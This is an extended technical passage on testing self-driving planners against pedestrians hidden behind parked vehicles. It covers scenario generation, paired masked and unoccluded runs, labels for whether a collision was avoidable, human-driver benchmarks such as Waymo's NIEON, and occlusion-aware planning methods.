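Most requests fail because the program can't find a suitable hidden start. Ma and colleagues requested 130,140 pedestrians, and the program found a start for 22.6% of them. The network then produced a valid trajectory for 90.5% of those starts, and in 96.6% of the valid trajectories both exposure and contact fell within 0.2 seconds of the requested times. About one request in five became an on-time test, for a total of more than 25,000. The median error in the window was 0.1 seconds.

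To find out where this accuracy comes from, Ma and colleagues removed parts of the method and compared the results on a subset of the recordings. With the full method, 96.8% of valid pedestrian trajectories were on time. This fell to 93.5% when the network received only the contact point and its time, and to 66.3% when it received neither point, although the hidden starts and the checks stayed the same.

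A version of OnCue that replaced the network with preset speed plans produced valid pedestrians for 94.2% of starts, and 99.9% of those were on time, both higher rates than with the network. But the network made the pedestrians move more naturally. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the gap between generated and recorded pedestrian speeds was 0.305 m/s with the network and 0.648 m/s with the preset plans. A tester who cares only about when the child appears could use the simpler version. With either version, around 14% of the generated pedestrians collided with a recorded road user along the way, because recorded traffic can't move to avoid them.

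Ma and colleagues also compared OnCue with five existing generators, but only for vehicles. OnCue matched the requested window in 92.8% of 2,624 requests. The next best generator, KING, which adjusts a vehicle's steering and acceleration until it causes a collision, matched it in 42.1%. This comparison favours OnCue because none of the other generators takes a requested time as input, and because the 2,624 requests were ones for which OnCue had already produced a valid result. Across all 6,054 vehicle requests with a hidden start, the figures were 40.2% for OnCue and 27.3% for KING. This smaller lead may not hold for pedestrians.

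### When the tested car is early or late

On a fixed timetable, a planner that drives faster or slower than OnCue's reference car can miss the child without having responded to her.

Ma and colleagues deal with this by making standing pedestrians wait for a trigger that depends on the tested car's position and speed, while moving pedestrians keep to a fixed timetable. In 59 tests with standing pedestrians whom a car could still avoid once they became visible, PDM-Closed hit the pedestrian in 33.9% of cases with a fixed timetable and 45.8% with the trigger. In 16 harder tests, where the search had found a safe manoeuvre only if the pedestrian was visible earlier, a deliberately slow planner hit nobody with the timetable and two people with the trigger. The second comparison is very small, but it shows how a fixed timetable can make a slow car look safer than it is.

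The trigger introduces its own bias. Real children don't time their steps to a car's position, so a triggered test measures how a planner handles bad timing but not how often bad timing occurs.

### What the pedestrian can see

The pedestrians described so far all ignore the car once they have set off. Some testers want more varied behaviour. Ma and colleagues cite *Generating Scenarios with Diverse Pedestrian Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Priisalu, Pirinen and colleagues, 2022) as earlier work on generating the motion of hidden pedestrians. A pedestrian who reacts to traffic needs some model of what she perceives, just as the car does.

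*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) models crossing the road as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) from the pedestrian's point of view. The simulated pedestrian can attend to only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres. She judges a vehicle's distance from the angle at which she sees it, with some random error in the angle. When the vehicle is far away, a small error in angle causes a large error in distance. She estimates speed and acceleration from these noisy distances.

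Wang and colleagues trained the pedestrian by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. It can stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. It chooses among these actions every 0.3 seconds, and a change takes another 0.35 seconds on average to carry out. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for being hit, with smaller penalties for waiting, running, stepping back and coming within 3 metres of a vehicle.

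The simulated pedestrian learned to hesitate and turn back without being programmed to do either. Wang and colleagues compared its behaviour with ten findings from research on real pedestrians, using 6,000 simulated crossings and a set of controlled trials. It hesitated more and abandoned more crossings in dense traffic, and after a long wait it accepted gaps it had earlier refused. Like real people, it also had the dangerous habit of stepping out more readily in front of a faster car than a slower one the same number of seconds away. A car 4 seconds away is 56 metres off at 50 km/h but only 33 metres off at 30 km/h, so a person who judges mainly by distance will make this mistake.

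For most of the ten findings, Wang and colleagues checked only whether the simulated pedestrian's behaviour changed in the same direction as people's. They compared two sets of results directly with data from an experiment on human participants, and the trends matched but the exact crossing times did not. The evidence on running is weak because the odds of running rose by only about 10% with each step up in traffic density, and the confidence interval extended down to no change. Vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3% of 2,000 for CARLA's standard pedestrian, but real people are hit far less often than either.

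The model covers only marked crossings, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks richer reasoning about occlusion. This is a serious gap for the van scene, because a van that hides the child from the car will usually hide the car from the child too. The model limits how many vehicles the pedestrian notices, but Wang and colleagues describe no check on whether something blocks her view of them. She might wait behind a van for a car she couldn't see, which would be full observability on the pedestrian's side. A tester would have to give her a visibility mask of her own.

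With that mask, her reactions would sometimes help. Suppose she first sees the car as she passes the van's corner, with 1 metre between the van and the car's path. She needs roughly 0.35 to 0.65 seconds to reach her next decision and physically respond. If she is walking, she covers 0.4 to 0.8 metres in that time and can stop short of the car's path, but if she is running, she covers 1.1 to 2 metres and is already in it.

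A pedestrian who reacts to the car is more realistic but can make a bad planner look good, because a test that counts only collisions misses the ones she prevented by jumping back. A pedestrian who keeps walking is a simpler way to measure what the planner can do by itself. The reacting pedestrian is better for testing whether the car confuses people, for example by slowing down and then speeding up again while she is deciding what to do.

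### Searching for the worst case

A tester can use a program to search for encounters that the planner handles badly, rather than choosing them in advance. *Automated Generation of Dynamic Occlusion-Caused Collisions* (Dykhne, 2024) does this for vehicles hidden by other moving vehicles. Its method, OCC-Gen, adds one vehicle on a conflicting path and another that blocks the view. It keeps the scene only if the planner crashes when the view is blocked but not when it is clear. The University of Waterloo's project summary, *Generating Occlusion-Caused Collision Test Scenarios*, reports that OCC-Gen produces such collisions more efficiently and with more variety than earlier methods, across many intersections.

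Ma and colleagues applied the same filter to 515 of their own tests, using PDM-Closed as the planner, and it kept 56. Each scene in a collection like this contains a crash that better visibility would have prevented, which makes the collection useful for diagnosis. It can't be used to estimate how often the planner crashes, because the filter keeps only tests that the planner fails.

*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) describes a search for the hidden vehicle that does the most harm even when the car responds well. The program first rules out impossible hiding places. It puts a hypothetical road user somewhere the car can't currently see and traces the road user's possible movements backwards. If every path it tries would have crossed ground that the car recently saw to be empty, the program discards that road user.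 Checking 20 earlier frames instead of one removed 22% of the hypothetical pedestrians and 18% of the vehicles. The share is probably higher for pedestrians because they move slowly, so a person hidden now must have been close by a moment ago, perhaps in plain view.

The second stage uses only vehicles. If *h* is the hidden vehicle's path, *e* is the car's response and *J* scores the car's progress, comfort and safety, the program looks for

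min_h max_e J(e, h)

For each hidden path that would lead to a collision with the car on its current course, the program finds the car's best response. It then selects the hidden path for which even the best response scores lowest. The car adopts that response as its new plan, and the search repeats until it can't lower the score any further.

Tan and colleagues tried this on eight traffic scenes. In six, the search found a hidden vehicle that would hit the car on its original course, but each time the car had a response that avoided the collision. The final scores ranged from 85 to 96 out of 100. The search found no such vehicle in the other two scenes, but one could still exist because the search covers a limited number of paths.

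This is only partly reassuring, because the program chooses each response knowing the hidden vehicle's whole path. Tan and colleagues describe no rule that makes the car wait until the vehicle is visible before responding, so some of the six collisions may be avoidable only by a driver who knows that path in advance.

For pedestrians, a worst-case search would also need a limit on speed, or it will keep finding people who sprint out from behind vans. With a sensible limit, it can check whether the planner needlessly hits any plausible pedestrian. One clear example is enough to reveal a defect, however rare the situation. But the search can't establish which defects to fix first, because that depends on how often each occurs.

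### From collisions per test to collisions per kilometre

A collision rate on generated tests depends heavily on which tests the tester includes. Ma and colleagues tested a simple planner that responds only to traffic it can see, on pedestrian tests that allowed a safe manoeuvre after the pedestrian came into view. It hit 18.8% of the pedestrians when every test counted equally and 6.5% when the tests were weighted. The two figures cover slightly different sets of tests, but most of the gap comes from the reaction windows, many of which were short. The planner hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests with a half-second window.

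The lower figure, 6.5%, isn't a real-world rate either, because its weights reflect how many tests of each kind OnCue was able to generate rather than how often people step out on real streets. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' test set has 50 scenarios with the car 1.10 to 1.15 seconds away and 50 with it 1.60 to 2.00 seconds away. The hardest range is an eighth as wide as the easiest but counts as much towards the overall score.

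To estimate collisions per kilometre, a tester needs the number of such encounters per kilometre, *λ*, the share of real encounters that are of each kind, *p*ᵢ, and the planner's collision rate for that kind, *c*ᵢ:

collisions per kilometre = λ × Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

The numbers below are invented. Planner A reacts well but drives fast past parked vans. Planner B slows down beside vans but sometimes fails to brake for a person in plain view.

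| Reaction window | Share of tests | Share of real encounters | Planner A hits | Planner B hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | one third | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| 1.5 s | one third | 18% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 s | one third | 80% | 1% | 6% |
| Average, all tests equal | | | 40% | 32% |
| Average, weighted by real encounters | | | 8% | 11% |

Planner B looks safer than Planner A when all tests count equally, but less safe once the tests are weighted. If a hidden pedestrian stepped out once every 10,000 kilometres, A would hit someone about once every 125,000 kilometres and B about once every 88,000. Using A's unweighted collision rate of 40% to predict collisions on the road would give one every 25,000 kilometres, which is five times too many.

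Real values for *λ* and *p*ᵢ are hard to find. Ma and colleagues found only three usable encounters in 33,648 recordings, and all three had windows of 4 seconds or more, so they give no basis for estimating how common half-second windows are. Testers invent pedestrians because real encounters are so rare, and for the same reason they lack the data to weight the results.

Even good traffic data would not be enough to set the weights, because the shares depend partly on the planner. A car that moves half a metre away from parked vans sees children sooner and turns some 0.5-second encounters into longer ones. Fixed weights would not reflect that improvement, so they would have to be calculated for each planner by simulating it on the same streets, among pedestrians who step out as often as real ones do.

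## Running the test with and without hidden road users, and judging the collisions

When a test hides occluded road users from the planner and the car hits a child stepping out from behind a van, the planner may have received her position too late, or it may have had enough time and braked badly. Repeating the test with her position given to the planner even while she is behind the van helps to separate these explanations. The tester also needs to find out what a better driver could have done from the same position as the car.

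### Pairing the runs

In the masked run, the planner's input leaves out everyone the car cannot see. In the unoccluded run, the sensors can see through the van but keep their usual range, and the car can still hit the van. Ma and colleagues ran all 644 of OnCue's closed-loop tests both ways. Planners had a median of about 2 seconds' more warning in the unoccluded runs.

A pair of runs can end in four ways.

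| Masked run | Unoccluded run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | No collision | Earlier sight of the pedestrian was enough to save her, given how this planner drives |
| Collision | Collision | The planner responds badly even with the information, or the information never reached it |
| No collision | No collision | The car reacted in time, had already slowed down, or happened to pass first |
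| No collision | Collision | The extra information changed the car's timing for the worse |

The last result is surprising, but it occurred in tests where the car could still avoid a hidden vehicle after it was exposed. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed hit 34.9% of these vehicles when they were masked and 38.2% when they were not.

For a fair comparison, both runs need the same planner settings, the same starting position and speed, the same traffic and the same pedestrian, moving at the same times. If the planner or the simulator uses random numbers, the tester should fix them or repeat each run many times. Ma and colleagues reran 397 tests that had fixed timetables and got the same outcomes, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences they found.

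If a pedestrian sets off when the car approaches, the paired runs can differ in the pedestrian's timing and the surrounding traffic as well as in the planner's information. Say a child waits behind the van until the car is 1.5 seconds from her path. In the masked run, the car approaches at 50 km/h and she sets off when it is 21 metres away. In the unoccluded run, the planner detects her waiting and slows to 30 km/h, so she sets off later, when the car is 12.5 metres away. By then, a cyclist who was beside the car in the masked run may have gone, leaving room to swerve. If the car stops well short of the van, she never sets off, and the test records no collision.

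To remove this problem, Ma and colleagues repeated the tests with standing pedestrians on a fixed timetable. In the 59 tests where a safe manoeuvre existed after exposure, a simple car-following planner hit 17 pedestrians when they were masked and 3 when they were not. PDM-Closed hit 20 and 15. Masking the pedestrians therefore greatly increased the simple planner's collisions even with identical timing, but PDM-Closed's difference of five tests is small enough to treat with caution.

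### Searching for a manoeuvre that would have worked

Paired runs show what one planner did with more information. OnCue instead searches 1,316 manoeuvres for any that could have avoided the collision, so its result doesn't depend on the planner under test.

At exposure, the program takes control of the reference car, which has so far ignored the hidden pedestrian, and tries out combinations of a speed plan and a steering plan. In the speed plan, the car can accelerate, hold its speed, brake at up to 8.3 m/s², or brake and then recover. In the steering plan, it can stay in its lane, move over, swerve and return, or change lanes. The program rejects a manoeuvre if the car hits the pedestrian, causes another collision, leaves the road or exceeds its physical limits.

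To save time, the program first tries a coarse set of 288 manoeuvres and goes on to the full library only if none of them is safe after exposure. The labels compare the set of safe manoeuvres that start at exposure, *S*(*t*ₑ), with the set that start when the pedestrian would have become visible if nothing had hidden her, *S*(*t*ᵥ):

| Label | Safe manoeuvre after exposure | Safe manoeuvre with earlier sight |
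|---|---|---|
| Reactive | *S*(*t*ₑ) has at least one | Not needed for the label |
| Anticipatory | *S*(*t*ₑ) is empty | *S*(*t*ᵥ) has at least one |
| Unresolved | *S*(*t*ₑ) is empty | *S*(*t*ᵥ) is empty |

Of the 277 pedestrian tests, 216 were Reactive and 61 were Anticipatory. All 15 Unresolved tests among the 644 involved hidden vehicles. Even these collisions might have been avoidable if the car had approached more slowly from the start. The program leaves a test unjudged if, for example, the recording ends too soon.

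The labels changed little when Ma and colleagues varied the details of the search. When they more than halved the rate at which braking could build up, 269 of the 277 pedestrian labels stayed the same. Adding manoeuvres had a somewhat larger effect. After they expanded the library from the coarse set to the full 1,316, the search found a safe late manoeuvre for 8.4% of the pedestrian cases previously labelled Anticipatory. Searching an even larger library would probably turn up a few more.

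Delay matters more, and a real planner may need time to judge whether a child at the edge of the van will stop. After a half-second delay, 81.9% of the Reactive pedestrian tests still had a safe manoeuvre.

### How three planners did

The table gives the share of pedestrians hit by the simple car-following planner, by PDM-Closed and by the learned planner LatentDriver. Ma and colleagues weighted the results by the number of eligible tests of each kind that OnCue had produced.

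| Planner | Anticipatory, masked | Anticipatory, unoccluded | Reactive, masked | Reactive, unoccluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following | 100% | 7.2% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 26.0% | 9.5% |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 68.1% |

The simple planner's 100% collision rate is less damning than it looks, because the way the tests were selected nearly guarantees it. The planner has the same controller and braking limits as the reference car and makes no allowance for people it can't see. When the hidden person comes into view, it is therefore in much the same position as the reference car and moving at much the same speed, and the search has already failed to find a safe manoeuvre from there.

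The 7.2% is more informative because it shows that ordinary car-following rules can avoid most of these pedestrians if they come into view earlier. However, that figure depends on how the tests are weighted. If every test counts equally, the simple planner hit 12 of the 61 revealed pedestrians, or about 20%.

PDM-Closed hit more than half of the Anticipatory pedestrians even when it received their positions early. This may be partly because its ordinary plans slow the car by at most 3 m/s², and it brakes harder only when it predicts a collision within two seconds. At 3 m/s², a car needs 4.6 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, even with no delay in braking.

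These figures are for a modified version of PDM-Closed. In the original, emergency braking works only at or below 18 km/h and reaches about 4 m/s². Ma and colleagues enabled it at every speed, raised its maximum to 8.3 m/s², and smoothed the planner's sideways movements. Without these changes, its masked collision rate across pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles rose from 29.8% to 49.8% in Reactive tests and from 75.8% to 83.2% in Anticipatory ones. Comparisons that give only a planner's name can therefore be misleading.

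LatentDriver's Anticipatory figures are identical in both runs. Ma and colleagues suspect that it often didn't get an earlier view of the road users, so the figures don't necessarily mean that it has no use for one. Its input covers a rectangle of 80 by 20 metres that reaches only 40 metres ahead. A pedestrian standing in plain view 50 metres ahead is therefore missing from the input in both runs. At 50 km/h, the car covers 40 metres in 2.9 seconds, so the rectangle can cut off much of the extra warning.

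The rectangle is unlikely to explain the Reactive results, though. A pedestrian who steps out 2 seconds ahead of a car at 50 km/h is 28 metres away, well inside the rectangle, yet LatentDriver hit more than two-thirds of the Reactive pedestrians. LatentDriver probably fails to respond to many people who are in its input. A tester can check this by recording both when each pedestrian becomes visible to the sensors and when she enters the planner's input.

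The Reactive results are the fairest comparison of the planners' reactions, and the simple planner did much better than PDM-Closed. A difference in speed is unlikely to explain the gap, because with the pedestrian removed from the Anticipatory scenes, PDM-Closed typically covered 41.1 metres in four seconds and the simple planner 40.9. LatentDriver covered 45.6 metres, and some of its collisions may be due to arriving faster, since the search started from the reference car's position and a faster car might already have lost its chance to avoid the pedestrian.

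A car can avoid the pedestrian and still drive unsafely. In the masked Anticipatory tests, LatentDriver avoided hitting 26.1% of pedestrians, but only 7.4% of its runs met Ma and colleagues' conditions for a safe response. A run fails those conditions if, among other things, the car causes another collision, leaves the road or never triggers the pedestrian's movement.

### Giving the planner more time

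Ma and colleagues' experiment with windows of 1, 2 and 3 seconds also covered 45 pedestrian situations. Each row below includes only the situations in which that row's planner completed valid masked runs at all three window lengths.

| Planner | Situations | Pedestrians hit, 1-second window | Pedestrians hit, 3-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following | 45 | 42.2% | 0% |
| PDM-Closed | 33 | 66.7% | 18.2% |
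| LatentDriver | 44 | 88.6% | 95.5% |

PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, and it improved almost as much with pedestrians. All 45 pedestrian situations were Reactive at every window, so the search had found a safe late manoeuvre even when the reference car had only one second. Lack of sight therefore can't be the only reason PDM-Closed collided at that window.

LatentDriver's increase for pedestrians was only three collisions, which could be chance. For cyclists, its collision rate rose from 66% to 82% across 162 situations.

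The slower cyclists in the longer-window tests make it harder for a car that arrives early to pass in front of them. Suppose the car's path is 2 metres wide and the planned contact is in the middle. A cyclist moving at 3 m/s enters the path a third of a second before that contact, while one moving at 1 m/s enters it one second before. A car that arrives 0.8 seconds early passes in front of the fast cyclist but hits the slow one, even if it drives the same way both times.

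The size of LatentDriver's lead fits this explanation. In the 29 situations where LatentDriver avoided a collision only in the short-window test, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist appeared in that test. In the 104 situations where it collided with both 1-second and 3-second windows, that lead was typically just 0.15 seconds.

The planner also braked less often when it had more time, braking at 3 m/s² or more in 25.9% of cyclist runs with the 1-second window and 13.3% with the 3-second window. It collided in at most 3.3% of the runs in which it braked this hard and in about 90% of the others. The planner can therefore avoid a cyclist by braking this hard, but it often doesn't.

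### When revealing the pedestrian prevents the collision

A collision can be avoidable even if it disappears once the planner can see the hazard. In the 56 tests that Ma and colleagues kept with the OCC-Gen filter, PDM-Closed hit a masked road user but avoided the same one when it was revealed. Under OnCue's labels, 35 of these tests (62.5%) were Reactive, meaning that the reference car still had a safe manoeuvre after exposure. Another 20 were Anticipatory and one was Unresolved.

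This can happen because extra warning makes up for poor braking. At 50 km/h with a half-second delay, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.37 seconds' warning to stop in time, while one that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 2.8 seconds. If a child comes into view 2 seconds before contact, the hard-braking car stops and the gentle one hits her. With another 2 seconds' warning, both cars stop. The paired runs therefore make the gentle car's failure look like a visibility problem, although harder braking would have prevented it.

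The disappearance of a collision is still some evidence that the car saw the hazard too late. Anticipatory tests made up 9.9% of the 515 tests before filtering and 35.7% of the 56 that remained. But this evidence is weak for any one case, and a tester who uses it to excuse collisions will excuse many that the planner could have prevented.

### The approach speed behind the label

An Anticipatory label is also limited because it depends on the reference car's speed. The walking child from the earlier calculation gives the car a window of 1.07 seconds, which is enough to stop from up to 33 km/h. A reference car travelling at 40 km/h can't stop in time, so the test is Anticipatory if swerving wouldn't work either. At 32 km/h the car can stop, so the same child behind the same van produces a Reactive test.

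Ma and colleagues found this effect when they regenerated their tests with a reference car whose desired speed was 20% lower. Only 53.7% of the Anticipatory pedestrian tests and 47.0% of the Anticipatory cyclist tests kept that label, and nearly all the others became Reactive. Fewer than 0.5% of the Reactive labels changed. Making the reference car keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead had a smaller effect, and 72.2% of the Anticipatory pedestrian labels stayed the same.

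About half of these pedestrians were therefore unavoidable at the original speed but avoidable at a lower one. An Anticipatory collision results from the speed the planner chose, so the tester should examine how the car approached the van rather than treat the collision as unpreventable.

Simpler checks have the same weakness. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of whether driving models react to hazards inserted into their path, counts a collision as unavoidable if a car starting at its recorded speed and staying on its recorded path couldn't prevent it with any constant braking up to 8 m/s². Unavoidable collisions occurred only with the shortest warning, half a second, where they made up 22% of cases in one dataset and 28% in the other. The check is easy to reproduce and doesn't depend on the model under test, but it leaves out whether the car could have swerved or approached more slowly.

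### Comparing the car with an attentive human

Another way to judge a collision is to ask whether a good human driver would have avoided it. Waymo does this with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* how the company uses the model to set a pass mark.

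The modelled driver's response time depends on how suddenly the danger develops:

response time = c + m × r

Here *r* is the time from the start of the surprising event to when the danger is clear, and *c* and *m* come from data on human drivers who were looking at the road. The modelled driver responds faster when the danger develops more abruptly. Waymo uses a smaller *c* for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, which makes the modelled driver respond faster and the test harder to pass.

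The simulation then runs the driver model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever gives the best result. A real driver has to pick one without knowing how it will turn out. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the model's braking force builds up at a constant rate to a maximum.

To pass, Waymo's software must do at least as well as NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. It must do so within each type of conflict, and also for vehicles as one group and pedestrians and cyclists as another. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5% for a child or 10% for an adult pedestrian.

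Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied the model to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts that another road user started, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. A difference of two collisions is small, but the software had the lower injury risk in all 16 conflicts. All the researchers work for Waymo.

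NIEON's main weakness in the case of a hidden child is that it inherits everything the tested car did before the conflict, including its speed. Scanlon and colleagues describe this starting point and class "managing occlusions" as conflict avoidance, which this test deliberately leaves out. If Waymo's car passes the van at 50 km/h, so does the modelled human. If the child then runs out too late for either to brake, they do equally badly, and the comparison gives no reason to slow down beside vans. Waymo also avoids filling the test set with cases where NIEON could not prevent a collision, although Kusano and colleagues say the company uses several other methods to decide whether its software is ready.

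This became a public argument after a crash in January 2026. A child ran out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting the child, who stood up and walked to the pavement. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

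In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this comparison starts too late. The crash happened within two blocks of a primary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman argues that a careful driver would have allowed for a child appearing, and notes that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution". He also told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records.

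The speeds that Waymo published allow a rough check of how much the approach mattered. For constant braking and a fixed reaction window, the earlier formula for impact speed gives the highest speed from which the car could have stopped:

v_stop = v − v_impact² / v

With *v* at 17 mph and an impact at 6 mph, the result is about 15 mph, so on these assumptions the car could have avoided the child by approaching only 2 mph more slowly. The modelled human, who reacted later, would have had to approach at about 5.5 mph to avoid the child. Waymo's faster braking was a large advantage, but a slightly slower approach might still have prevented the collision.

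The same objection may apply less to Waymo's newer model, ReD. Waymo (2026) says that it can represent a driver who anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. ReD keeps updating its estimates of what others will do and chooses between braking, swerving or both. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compared a model of this kind with people in a driving simulator, including some who faced a vehicle turning into their lane without giving way. Before using such a model to judge how a car approaches a parked van, a tester would want a similar comparison with careful people driving past places where a child might be hidden.

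That comparison matters because a model meant to represent a careful driver can still drive unlike one. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the two models that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping offers as examples of a "competent and careful" driver. They ran both models through 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three cases where they had not, so a tester using it would have judged those three collisions unpreventable. The other braked much earlier than the human drivers. The sample slightly favours the humans because it contains only drivers who avoided a crash, and it includes no pedestrians.

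### Dynamic occlusion risk

All these methods judge the car alone, but an obstruction can also hide the car from the other person. Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021), in *I Know You Can't See Me*, measure the danger to everyone involved when one moving vehicle hides another. They call it dynamic occlusion risk, or DOR:

DOR = S(plans if everyone sees everyone) − S(plans if everyone ignores hidden vehicles)

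*S* measures safety, here as the smallest gap between any two vehicles as they carry out their plans. If two cars would pass 4 metres apart with a clear view but collide when a lorry hides each from the other, the DOR is 4 metres. The plans come from game theory, in which each driver chooses the best action given what the others are likely to do. When the view is obstructed, each driver in effect plays a different game, because the drivers they can't see are missing from it.

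Kahn and colleagues used recordings of a busy Canadian intersection and searched for places where an extra vehicle would block someone's view. The recordings alone produced 2 collisions caused by occlusion, and adding vehicles raised the number to 80. In 69 of them, a driver had followed a turning vehicle across the intersection without being able to see the oncoming traffic. The two drivers could first see each other between 0.5 and 3 seconds before impact, 1.65 seconds on average.

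The DOR formula resembles a paired test, but it removes the obstruction for both the car and the hidden road user. OnCue's unoccluded runs change only what the planner receives, so the pedestrian walks out either way. In the van example, the DOR formula would also let the child see the car, and she might wait. A high DOR could then come from her blocked view, and in that case a better planner might not remove all the risk.

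DOR can also be zero in a deadly situation, because both its terms are zero if the cars collide whether or not the view is clear. A high DOR doesn't show whether a late manoeuvre would have prevented the collision. Kahn and colleagues discard a case if the view clears at once and emergency action prevents the crash, but this check doesn't cover cases where the view clears later and there is still time to brake. Their experiments cover only vehicles, and their method requires the tester to know how the planner chooses its actions.

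### What a test report should state

For a reader to judge a planner from its collisions with hidden pedestrians, the report should include the following.

- **The number of pairs with each of the four outcomes.** Two collision rates can't provide this. A fall from 20 collisions to 15 could mean that five pedestrians were saved, or that ten were saved and the car hit five new ones.
- **Results for Reactive, Anticipatory and Unresolved tests separately**, with the number of tests, any weights, and the unweighted figures.
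- **The car's speed and its distance from the parked vehicle at exposure**, for both the tested car and the reference car. Without these, nobody can tell whether an Anticipatory collision was due to a fast approach.
- **The limits of the search**, including the manoeuvres it tried, the hardest braking it allowed and any delay before it could act.
- **When the pedestrian entered the planner's input, when the car began to brake and how hard it braked.** These figures distinguish a good reaction from passing first.
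- **What counts as a collision, and the impact speed.** Ma and colleagues count contact with the pedestrian at any speed, even if the car has stopped. Waymo's count leaves out collisions with a stationary car and those that involve only its sides or rear.
- **How many pedestrians never set off, and how often the car arrived late.** Otherwise a car that stops in the road for no reason can appear to have a perfect record.
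- **Any changes to the planner**, such as a stronger emergency brake.
- **Progress with the pedestrian removed**, so that the reader can see how much of the planner's safety comes from driving slowly everywhere.

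## Testing planners that allow for people they cannot see

An occlusion-aware planner allows for road users it cannot see, so it may slow down or move over beside a parked van before any child appears. The designs differ in how they represent the hidden child. Some guarantee that the car will not hit the child, under assumptions that a tester needs to know. All of them reduce the car's progress somewhat, so a test that counts only collisions can give a perfect score to a planner that hardly moves.

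### Phantom road users with risk scores

The most direct method is to place a phantom road user, a hypothetical person or vehicle, in each dangerous hidden area. *Overcoming Blind Spots* (Moller, Trauth and Betz, 2024) describes FRENETIX-Occlusion, an open-source module that adds this method to an existing planner. The planner generates many trajectories, and the module checks them in four steps.

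1. It calculates which parts of the road the sensors can see, assuming that they see nothing beyond the road's edges.
2. It looks for hidden spots large enough to hold someone. It puts phantom pedestrians behind parked vehicles and round corners, and phantom cyclists or vehicles behind moving traffic.
3. It predicts each phantom's path at constant speed. Pedestrians walk straight across the road.
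4. It scores each trajectory for the danger of hitting a phantom and rejects any that exceeds the developer's limits.

One score is harm, *H*, the estimated probability that a collision would cause serious injury, given its speed and angle. Another is risk, which multiplies harm by the probability *p* of the collision and takes the worst case along the trajectory:

R = max(p × H)

A third measure, the brake threat number, is the braking needed to avoid the phantom divided by the car's maximum braking. With a limit of 0.2, the module rejects any trajectory that would need more than a fifth of that maximum.

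The limits can slow the car considerably. On a simulated street with parked vehicles, its lowest speed was 4.9 m/s with no limits, 3.8 m/s with a harm limit of 0.2, and 0.74 m/s (less than 3 km/h) with a harm limit of 0.1. The car avoided a collision at the strictest setting, but Moller and colleagues warn that looser limits can still allow one. A harm limit is especially restrictive because it applies however unlikely it is that anyone is there.

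The module does not guarantee safety, because it checks only for collisions with the phantom pedestrians it has placed. A child who starts from a different spot, or who runs when the phantom walks, may still be hit.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set closes this gap by containing every place a hidden person could be, given a maximum speed. The planner updates the set in two steps. It first expands the old set by the distance a person could have covered, and then removes every place that the sensors now show to be empty:

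new set = (old set, expanded by maximum speed × time) ∩ (area hidden now)

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a van that extends from 20 to 25 metres ahead. The van's sides are 2 and 4 metres from the path of the car's sensor. We want to know where people could be on a line along the pavement, 5 metres from that path. At the start, the van hides the part of this line between 25 and 62.5 metres ahead, and the rest is empty. People walk along the line at no more than 1.5 m/s. All distances in the table are from the car's starting position.

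| Time | Hidden by the van | Old set after expansion | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 to 62.5 m | | 25 to 62.5 m |
| 1 s | 22.5 to 47.5 m | 23.5 to 64 m | 23.5 to 47.5 m |
| 2 s | 20 to 32.5 m | 22 to 49 m | 22 to 32.5 m |

In two seconds the set shrinks from 37.5 metres to 10.5. It shrinks mostly at the far end, where the car can now see past the front of the van and the pavement is empty. At the near end, the van now hides the pavement from 20 metres onwards, but nobody can be between 20 and 22 metres, because to get there they would have had to walk through a stretch the car could see was empty. A planner without memory would still have to allow for someone in those two metres.

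The set can also grow. If the car stopped at this point, its view would no longer improve, and within another two seconds the set would fill the whole hidden stretch again.

This example has only one dimension, so it leaves out people who come out of a doorway or climb out of the van. A real planner works in two dimensions and has to account for them.

### Plans with a way out

Some earlier planners kept the car out of the whole reachable set throughout the plan. Zhang and Fisac object that this set grows quickly and that the method ignores the car's ability to react later. In four seconds, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 6 metres, enough to get from behind the van into the middle of the lane. Such a planner would treat the lane as blocked, even if the car could easily stop once she came into view.

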